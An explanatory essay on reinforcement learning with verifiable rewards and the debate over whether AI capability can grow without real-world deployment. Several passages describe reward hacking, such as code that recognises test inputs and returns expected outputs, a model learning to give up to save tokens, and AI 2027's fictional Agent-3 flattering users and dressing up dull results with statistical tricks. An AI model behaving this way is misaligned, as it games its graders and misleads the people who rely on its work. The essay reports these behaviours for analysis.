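# Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and whether AI capability can grow without real-world deployment

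## How training on automatically checked tasks works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is a method of training language models. A model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. The tasks are mostly mathematics problems, programming exercises and simulated computer work. OpenAI made the method widely known in September 2024, and by the end of 2026 it had become one of the largest uses of computing power in AI development.

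RLVR is also at the centre of a disagreement about how quickly AI will change the world. Some forecasters expect AI to match or exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work within years, as the scenario *AI 2027* describes. They cite RLVR as an example of capability growing inside a company's own data centres, without wider adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did. They argue that most consequential tasks are hard to check automatically, and that AI systems will have to learn them through use.

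### From predicting text to practising tasks

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, a developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. The usual measure of success is the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text.

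Prediction on this scale teaches a model a great deal about facts, languages and how proofs and programs usually go, but it does not make the model good at completing tasks. In a report on its own reasoning model, Microsoft AI (2026) says the early stages of training give "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but do not settle how the model should behave, how it should solve long tasks or how much computation it should use on an answer. For example, a model fresh from pretraining may well respond to a hard exam question by writing another question, because that is what tends to come next on an exam paper.

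Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. A language model acts by writing text or issuing commands to a computer. Nobody has to show it a good solution, which DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, saw as the main attraction. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued that human-written examples of reasoning are expensive and that a model which only copies them cannot surpass them.

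In each round of RLVR, the training system draws a task from a stock of tasks. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A verifier, a program or procedure that marks answers automatically, gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, and the next round starts with the slightly altered model. Below, "base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning in question.

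DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over the whole run.

### Turning marks into an update

A mark means little by itself. Getting an easy problem right is no news, while getting right a problem that the model nearly always fails is worth a lot. So the algorithm needs a baseline, some idea of how well the model usually does on the task at hand. An older and widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model, often about as large as the first, which has to learn alongside it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It throws out the second model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

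advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a problem 8 times and succeeds twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Other results for a group of 8 follow from the same arithmetic:

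| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A lone success gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure gets a negative one of the same size. In the first and last rows, where all 8 attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model has used computing time on 8 attempts, but this comparison gives it no direction in which to change.

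Hard problems take a lot of compute because they require many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. With 64 attempts, the number used in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, it will still fail them all about 53% of the time. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older methods because it scores each attempt only relative to the others on the same prompt.

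The other remedy is to choose tasks of the right difficulty. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tried this in *REASONING GYM* on a toy task, spelling words backwards. One copy of a small model began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70% over 20 training steps. Another copy got words of all lengths from the start. The first copy learned faster and ended up better, even on the longest words. Researchers disagree about whether a method that needs an occasional success can ever produce an ability the base model lacked. They investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

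After calculating the advantages, GRPO raises the probability of every token in the attempts that scored above average and lowers it in the rest. To keep the changes small, it stops counting further change in a token's probability as an improvement once that probability has moved too far from its old value, and it penalizes the model for differing from a reference copy.

In its basic form, this is a crude way to assign credit, because all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If an attempt has nine good steps and fails because of a mistake in the tenth, training penalizes all ten equally. Training favors good steps overall only because, over very many attempts, they appear more often in successes than in failures. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each step separately, but this requires a way to judge individual steps, which is harder to obtain than a known final answer.

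### Three verifiers

The simplest verifiers are for mathematics. DeepSeek-AI told its model to put the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it and compare it with the known answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a formula in which the reward is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise, so 1/2 matches 0.5. The reward depends only on the final answer. If the correct answer is 204, forty lines of sound algebra that end in 203 get a reward of 0, while a flawed solution that happens to reach 204 gets 1. DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero also received a separate reward for using tags to separate its reasoning from its answer.

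For code, the verifier runs the model's program on a set of tests. If an exercise asks for a function that finds the median of a list, the tests might check that it returns 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. The verifier accepts any solution that behaves properly, including one that nobody had thought of. It also accepts a program that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well with the grader without doing the task as intended.

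Training on a workplace task takes more setup, because the model has to act over many steps and its actions have to have effects. Developers call the simulated setting an environment. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* lists its parts: the task, the harness through which the model interacts with it, and the grading rubric.

A training task might simulate a customer-service desk. A customer emails to say that they ordered one kettle but received two, and asks for the extra charge back. The model can read the email, search an order database, look up the refund policy, issue a refund and send a reply. When it stops, a script checks the database. The reward is 1 if there is exactly one refund, on the right order and for the price of one kettle, if no other record has changed, and if a reply went to the right address. The training system then restores the database and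 runs the task again, perhaps thousands of times in parallel.

The script can't check whether the reply was courteous. For that, developers often have another model grade the text against a rubric, a written list of criteria, which brings back some of the judgement that automatic checks were supposed to remove. Somebody also had to create the policy, the database and the customer, at some expense. Mathematics problems and puzzles are much cheaper to produce. Stojanovski and colleagues released more than 100 task generators, covering subjects including algebra, logic, graphs and games, each with its own verifier and a difficulty setting. The generators can produce unlimited new problems, and no person needs to check the answers.

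### The contrast with training on human preferences

Before RLVR, reinforcement learning for language models used a different source of reward. The standard recipe came from OpenAI's InstructGPT in March 2022, and *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes its three steps. First, the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. People then compare alternative answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

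A reward model estimates what people like, so it can score qualities that no rule can, such as tact or clarity. Training with reward models is a large part of why chatbots are pleasant to use. But the estimate is sometimes wrong, and a language model trained on it for long enough learns to exploit the errors to score well, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models in its reasoning training. It did use them for the finished R1 model, which had to be helpful as well as correct, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

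The preferences did not come directly from people in that case either. DeepSeek-AI had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. These comparisons are still opinions, whereas a test suite shows as a matter of fact whether a program passes its tests, and gives the same result however many times it is run. The suite itself can still be incomplete or badly written. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* draws a similar contrast between subjective reading preferences and the checkable answers of mathematics and code.

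### From o1 to the training runs of 2026

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, on September 12, 2024. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, a model without this training, solved 12%. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation for each answer. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

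The gains varied by task from the start. People comparing anonymous answers from an early version of o1 and from GPT-4o clearly preferred o1's on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks.

OpenAI's announcement didn't explain its training method. DeepSeek-AI published one in January 2025 and released its models for download. It made R1-Zero by training its base model using GRPO with rule-based rewards and no worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, again with a single attempt per problem. Taking the most common of many answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's attempts also grew longer, and it began to go back over its work and try other approaches without having been shown how. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who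 called the model "quite influential".

R1-Zero, which produced the celebrated result, was trained on checkable tasks alone, but it was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese within one answer, was hard to read and did poorly at writing and general questions. To build R1, the version the public used, DeepSeek-AI put back some of what it had left out: a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a further round of imitation and the preference rewards.

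Kaplan's article of December 4, 2026 offers some evidence of how much reinforcement learning adds to pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, presents this evidence in a table. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than the later reasoning model o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. These pairs don't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the models also differ in other parts of their later training and in how long they think. Still, something after pretraining made a large difference, and OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as the main new element in o1.

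Companies have since enlarged that ingredient enormously. Lambert, who heads Trillium Labs, told an online audience in December 2026 that training now spans about a million environments, and that big runs occupy more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. The lecture compares the processor time that three models took:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
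|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 (estimate) |

Beam comes from Reflection AI, an American company that releases its models openly. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Beam's four-week training run used more than 100 million rollouts, roughly twenty times the R1-Zero total. Including experiments and evaluations, the company started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which a model practises. Reflection penalised the model for using more tokens than it needed. Its technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, said that if a team does this naively, the model learns not to solve the task,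 because giving up uses the fewest tokens.

Only outside estimates are available for the largest companies. Lambert reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pretraining falls from 67% of their computing at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while reinforcement learning and other late-stage training rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and the second category is broader than RLVR. Lambert also points out that processor time overstates the arithmetic involved, because much of it is spent generating attempts, which uses the chips less fully than pretraining does. Even if the figures are discounted generously for this, a stage that took a twentieth of the pretraining effort for R1 has become one of the main uses of computing in building a model.

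### What "without deployment" can mean

Deployment is the use of an AI system for real work, outside its developer's training and testing. The claim that capability can grow without deployment has at least three meanings, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

In the most modest sense, growth without deployment means that a model can improve without customers adopting it. RLVR allows this. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose fivefold during a training run, before anyone outside the company could use the model. Customers may still matter because their payments help buy processors. A company that sold nothing would eventually have to stop training for lack of money, even if it still had tasks for the model to learn from.

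A stronger version of the claim is that a model can improve without data from its users. How many users a company has doesn't determine how much of their data it trains on, and a company can have millions of customers and never train on what they type. The rule-based part of DeepSeek-R1's training needed only problems and a way to check them. The preference part, which covered tasks the rules couldn't check, took its prompts partly from public datasets and partly from users who had agreed to share theirs. Some developers want to use much more user data. The Sequoia Capital page urges companies to set up loops between product and model, so that what an organisation knows builds up in the model's parameters over time. User data here excludes pretraining text, which is a vast record of human activity but mostly not of people using AI.

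The strongest version of the claim is that a model can improve without experiments in the physical or social world. Whether this is true depends on the subject. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to judge an answer to it, and a program comes close, provided the tests cover what its users will want. The mock service desk contains only what its builders put there. If they assumed that customers accept a polite refusal, a model will learn the same assumption, and more rollouts will not correct it. No existing data can establish whether a new alloy cracks in the cold or whether voters will accept a new tax, so someone has to test these in the world.

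That person could work for the AI company. If the company connected its model to robotic chemistry equipment and trained it on the results, the company would need no customers or user data, but it would still have to wait for the reactions to finish.

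## The normal-technology case that consequential tasks need feedback from the field

Delays like this one are central to the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change most work, but slowly, partly because they think an AI system can learn to do consequential work only through a long cycle of building, use and correction.

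### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as coding agents. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new habits, kinds of organisation and laws.

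The main historical example in the normal-technology case is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened a central generating station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners had replaced steam engines with electric motors, left everything else where it was, and gained little. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

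RLVR is a method, and the essay states that its case about AI's impact would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) repeated the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new readers. They told those readers that they expect slow effects "not because capabilities will hit a wall", and that an impressive new model should not change anyone's mind either.

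One of the guide's examples is reasoning models. Almost a year after OpenAI put its first "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day, even though the models were a large advance in method and were available to hundreds of millions of people. But the guide adds that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, which suggests that a good product decision can sometimes remove a barrier very quickly.

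The dispute over RLVR is mostly about the stage between method and adoption, and whether a laboratory can build an application that does consequential work or only a method that might one day do it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that applications have become easier to build in some fields, but not where the work is consequential, hard to simulate, and costly to get wrong. They describe the trend as a "ladder of generality" on which each new rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Machine learning let programmers supply examples instead of working out the logic themselves, and language models then made a translation program almost trivial to build. If the trend held for every kind of task, it would eventually lead to a system that does everything without further development.

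### AlphaZero and the self-driving car

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules. In a mid-2024 newsletter post, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why this worked so well. The program calculated heavily during each game, so it played better than its neural network could have by quick judgement alone. It then trained the network on those games. The improved network, with the same heavy calculation, produced still better games, and the cycle repeated. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that both men reviewed in draft, AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history within three hours of training.

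Chess suits this approach because a computer can simulate the whole game. The program uses the same rules as the real game, losing harms nobody, and the number of games is limited only by the number of processors.

Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle. A car that drove a little better could go out in more realistic conditions, where it collected better data that engineers used to improve it again. This took more than two decades because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, safety limits how far each round can expand on the one before.

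Suppose a self-driving car makes a certain dangerous mistake once every million miles, and its makers trust it only enough to run 100 cars for 200 miles a day each. The fleet covers 20,000 miles a day, so the mistake appears about once every 50 days, and collecting ten examples takes more than a year. A fleet of 10,000 cars would collect them in five days, but it would also make two dangerous mistakes a day on public roads, before the makers trust the car enough to run that many.

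Engineers can simulate driving too, but the simulator has the same weakness as the mock service desk. *Lab vs. Life* describes a night when Waymo self-driving cars crowded into a parking lot set aside for idle vehicles and kept honking at one another. An engineer probably wouldn't have thought to write that scenario into a simulator in advance.

If self-driving cars were slow to improve because their mistakes were dangerous and their surroundings hard to simulate, then learning should be fast wherever a computer can simulate a task faithfully and failure does no harm. This is a large concession, and Narayanan and Kapoor said roughly the same in the 2024 post, before OpenAI announced o1. They named code generation as an important field where self-play might be valuable, doubted that self-play could bring indefinite improvement at open-ended tasks such as translation, and expected fields that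 suit it to be "the exception rather than the rule". R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics are therefore consistent with their view. They have not estimated how large the exception is, and much of their disagreement with short-timeline forecasters is about its size.

They also apply the lesson to tasks much less dangerous than driving, such as booking travel or answering customers. They say errors in these tasks are still costly enough that learning from real experience is not straightforward. But self-driving cars are a weaker guide here, because a wrong refund on a kettle costs a shop only the price of the kettle, and a large retailer might accept thousands of such errors while a model learned. Their reasoning suggests that customer service will take longer to master than chess, but gives no particular reason to expect it to take twenty years. One reader of *Lab vs. Life* also objected that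 teenagers learn to drive in a few tens of hours, so the trouble may have been that the cars learned badly. Short-timeline forecasters press this objection much further.

### Knowledge inside organisations

Even where mistakes do little harm, a developer may lack the knowledge that the work requires. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, meaning that its people use it but have never written it down. A new assistant in the kettle shop soon learns which supplier tends to send everything twice and which customers the owner never refuses, though neither is in the refund policy. They conclude that the cycle of building and use will have to run separately in each sector and, for complex work, perhaps in each organisation, so developers cannot do all the learning at once. Where written records exist, their owners may not want to give them to an AI company,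 and in fields such as health care the law may forbid it.

As an example of a developer seeking this kind of knowledge, the guide says OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on a system that recommends how much pesticide to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies are starting to accept that they must do the hard work of adoption.

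Records can also be misleading. The essay's example is a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing its predictions relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. A verifier built from the same records would have rewarded predictions based on those prescriptions. Still, a careful auditor could have found the fault by checking the list of inputs before any hospital used the tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing to improve.

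Use alone does not teach a model anything lasting. A 2025 follow-up essay gives the hypothetical example of a model that meets a software library released after its training. With enough documentation and instruction from a user, the model may eventually complete the task, but its parameters don't change, and the next user has to give the same help. A developer gains from deployment only if it collects such experiences and trains on them.

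### Experiments on people and institutions

The shop's knowledge already exists in somebody's head, but Narayanan and Kapoor see a harder limit where nobody has the knowledge yet. They argue that new science and social science will probably require interacting with people and organisations, or experimenting on them, in areas from drugs to economic policy. Such experiments can harm the people involved. They write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let developers scale them up rapidly. Like much of their essay, this is both a forecast and a recommendation, and the forecast could prove wrong if a government in a hurry ignored the recommendation.

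In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) said that the hard part of developing a medical treatment is the clinical trial, which often needs thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. No amount of computation in a laboratory replaces it. He used weather forecasting to illustrate a different kind of limit. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, nobody will ever forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent they are. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit in them.

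Clinical trials limit how soon anyone can know whether a particular drug works, but they may not limit how good a model can become at proposing drugs, because it can learn from decades of past trials. The medical example is therefore better evidence that AI's effects will arrive slowly than that its abilities will grow slowly.

### Strong AGI and the world outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor made their boldest claim about AI capability itself in November 2025, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay written with three *AI 2027* authors. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The essay defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI systems that learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor argue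 that strong AGI, like any other notion of AGI, is "a joint property of the system and its ...". They do not expect anyone to develop it in a laboratory, for instance by scaling up language models. They think building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

The joint essay barely explains the phrase about a joint property. It could reasonably mean that a model can do an accountant's job only with a particular firm's records, software, permissions and clients, so no laboratory test could show whether it can do the job.

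Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or lost its usefulness if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. High test scores would be weaker evidence against it, because they consider capability benchmarks a poor measure of real work. Everyone who wrote the joint essay thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat the best humans on every capability benchmark in the leading companies' reports of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

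They are less comfortable about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors. The guide argues that RSI would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside those systems, and a better technical design cannot overcome them. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved".

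That admission is hard to reconcile with the claim that their argument would hold even with arbitrarily fast methods, unless we separate two of their beliefs. The first is that AI's effects will be slow because institutions, laws and clinical trials are slow, and faster AI research would leave most of these constraints in place. The second is that strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory. A company that had automated its own research would severely test the second belief, and could do so long before the effects were visible in the wider economy.

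Commentators sometimes overstate the normal-technology claim. *Lab vs. Life*, for example, describes it as saying that every step of AI progress must wait for the previous version to be widely deployed. The original essay says this only of consequential applications. It treats limits on how fast methods can advance as a separate matter, worth discussing but not needed for its argument.

### The Goodhart Singularity

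None of these texts explains in much detail why a very capable system could not work out what it needed to know from inside a data centre. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) tries to do so. Reed writes that, to his knowledge, people who stress the importance of diffusion have not said clearly why superintelligence would have to wait for thousands of ordinary deployments. The argument he offers is his own, and he does not share Narayanan and Kapoor's general outlook. He thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

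Reed observes that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, which would account for their very uneven abilities. For most tasks, he argues, AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The web is full of descriptions, commentary and advice about tasks, but it rarely records the steps someone took to do them. Code is the exception, because a program is itself text and programmers have published enormous amounts of it. Reed compares training for most other work to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. He adds that learning more efficiently from data doesn't help where there is no data, though short-timeline forecasters dispute this.

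Reed has two objections to simulating the missing practice. An isolated laboratory can't tell whether its simulated practice improves the real skill, because it sees only its own test scores. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A model that improved itself against such tests would appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at the tests.

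His other objection is that some of the information does not exist yet. He calls this a Hayekian point, though he notes that the economist Ludwig von Mises made it before Friedrich Hayek did. What buyers will pay for a new product and how rivals will respond to it are not settled until they act. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks on his strategy before each session, but his predictions are worthless within about five minutes because the other players have plans too. He expects a system that had improved itself in isolation to fare much the same when it first encountered the economy. He argues that the system could not avoid this by inventing a superb method for learning on the job, because it would need a varied set of real problems to find out which method was best.

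The Hayekian argument is persuasive for work whose outcome depends on how other people react, such as setting prices, negotiating or winning elections. It is much weaker for reading an X-ray or finding the fault in a circuit, which don't involve anyone's undiscovered preferences. The claim that companies lack practice data is also less certain than the essay makes it sound, and Reed himself calls it partly a guess.

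He allows some exceptions. Besides coding, AI companies do some of their own marketing, communications and legal work, so they can learn by being their own customers. They could go further and recreate parts of the economy, building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed says this too would be slow and expensive. But it would not require outside customers, so his argument applies much less to growth without commercial deployment than to growth without contact with the world.

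### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said about verifiers since

The 2025 essay separated easy cases from hard ones mainly by whether a computer could simulate the task and how serious a mistake would be. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan also separated them by whether the task is verifiable. He said that AI remains much better at verifiable tasks and will keep getting better at technical skills, most of which are verifiable. The speed and efficiency of AI systems are verifiable too, so he thinks self-improvement could raise them a great deal in the near term. He considers some form of self-improvement achievable in the laboratory.

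His main contrasting example was creativity, which he called "the epitome of an unverifiable task" and for which nobody has a clear test. He allowed that there might be a few counterexamples in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But he thought language models were nowhere near making discoveries that connect distant fields. He offered his explanations for this as hypotheses that still needed testing. Mathematics has advanced a good deal since the talk, so this is the part of the talk most open to challenge.

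Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues also credited AI agents with more independence in a May 2026 newsletter post. Google had announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $917. They criticised Google for withholding the code and logs, and noted that students often build simple operating systems as an exercise and that many examples are online. But they still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no human help.

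In the keynote, Narayanan uses software engineering as his example of what remains. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, which involves finding out what customers need, and delivering the result, which includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. AI is speeding up the coding but, he says, not the other two parts. He also lists barriers to wider economic change, including reliability, connections to existing systems, the tacit knowledge of professions, and regulation. He thinks no laboratory will remove these barriers and that people will work through them over decades of gradual adoption.

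Narayanan went further in a later Substack note, prompted by a chart of how much of its own work Anthropic has automated. He predicts that people will be able to hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, and will keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. His group had found in experiments that AI agents were weak in creativity and judgement when they did open-ended research. He set those findings aside for the sake of argument, because developers might soon overcome the weaknesses.

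This is a much bigger concession than the 2024 one about self-play, which covered only the exceptional fields in which a machine could improve by practice. It allows that AI may take over every task that someone can specify, so the case for a lasting human bottleneck now depends on the work between those tasks. That work could shrink, because developers have a strong commercial reason to turn as much of it as they can into tasks with a grader.

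## The forecasters' case that capability can grow inside the laboratory

Short-timeline forecasters expect AI companies to turn a great deal of work into tasks with a grader, beginning with their own research. No single forecaster has set out every step from verifiers to rapid progress, but put together from several of them, the argument goes like this:

1. Verifiers supply a training signal without users. R1-Zero has already shown this for mathematics.
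2. AI companies can produce enough tasks to train on. The test is whether anyone can build automatic checks and simulated workplaces for consequential work, as they have for mathematics and code.
3. The training produces abilities that are new and large. The tests are whether a model learns to do things its base model could not, and whether its higher scores become dependable work in the field.
4. Those abilities either transfer to tasks that no verifier can mark, or are enough to automate AI research, which then supplies whatever is missing. The tests are how far gains carry over to unchecked tasks, and whether AI research is itself a checkable task.
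5. So slow adoption in the wider economy does not slow the growth of capability.

Even if all the premises are true, AI companies still need customers to help pay for training. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, that takes in $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing.

*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* examines the boldest version of the argument, that RLVR alone could bring about a singularity, or runaway technological change. It divides the possible routes into AI research, custom environments, hacking and mathematics. Most forecasters rely on AI research, because a model that was superhuman at mathematics or hacking would still lack the skills to run a hospital.

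### AI companies as the first adopters

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply identifies AI companies, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI well and can start using a new model as soon as it works. If their models speed up AI research, the next models arrive sooner and speed it up further, even if a hospital takes ten years to approve a diagnostic tool.

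In this argument, the cycle of building, use and correction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe takes place entirely inside one company. The researchers who build a coding agent also use it, see where it fails and train the next version. Many of the barriers that slow other industries are low here, because the company's own staff have the tacit knowledge and a failed small experiment wastes only some computing time. Reed also allowed for this exception when he noted that AI companies can be their own customers.

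The government and the military are less relevant to how capability grows. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. This is evidence of AI's influence, but it gives no reason to think the models improved as a result.

The reply also argues that adoption outside the laboratory is already fast, because the boldest users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This argument could hold even if the main one is wrong, because if models did need experience from the field, rapid adoption would supply a lot of it.

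The forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically only when AI can do all of AI research. In the joint Asterisk essay, they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that automating one part of the research leaves some other part as the bottleneck, so progress speeds up only moderately.

### How the models in *AI 2027* learn

In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is training a model called Agent-2 almost continuously in January 2027, using reinforcement learning on "lots of video games, lots of coding challenges, lots of research tasks". Each day's version learns partly from data that the previous day's version generated. OpenBrain does not release the model. According to a footnote, further training is still bringing large returns, so the company has no particular reason to launch a product.

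OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. The scenario's estimate is about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year. OpenBrain's model therefore improves without customers but still depends on a great deal of human work.

In March, OpenBrain greatly improves a method called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using extra computation to get a better answer than the model normally gives, for instance by letting it think for longer or choosing the best of many attempts. Distillation means training the model to produce answers of that quality directly. The company then repeats both steps with the improved model.

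Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts, at least one will be correct about 89% of the time, and a verifier can pick it out for the model to learn from. Without a verifier, an attempt chosen at random is still correct only 20% of the time. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the method depends on verification, and says early versions worked on mathematics and code because those have clear answers. In its scenario, models by March 2027 are good enough at making subjective judgments, such as how good a piece of work is, to extend the method to many other tasks.

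That is a very large step, and the scenario gives little reason to expect it by then. Its account of how the models go wrong is even a reason to doubt it. Agent-3, the next model, flatters its users and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Outside a fairly narrow checkable domain, the training cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest, and a grader with that weakness would also reward work that merely looks good. The two parts of the story are compatible if the grader is right often enough for real skill to improve along with skill at getting high grades, but how often it is right is an empirical question.

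In the forecasters' scenario, some skills are harder to train than others. "Research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, lags behind coding because feedback takes longer and there is less data. OpenBrain responds by giving a thousand copies of the model a few hundred GPUs and some research challenges, and scoring them higher for more impressive progress. Even in June 2027, removing the human researchers would slow the work by half.

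### Where the forecasts rest on other evidence

The dates in *AI 2027* come mainly from trends, the most important of which was measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For o3 this horizon was about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

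Ten more doublings would turn 110 minutes into nearly 1,900 hours, or about a working year. They would take almost six years at seven months each, or a little over three at four months each, the faster rate that *AI 2027* reports from 2024 onwards. The forecasters then estimate how much harder real work is than METR's tasks, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

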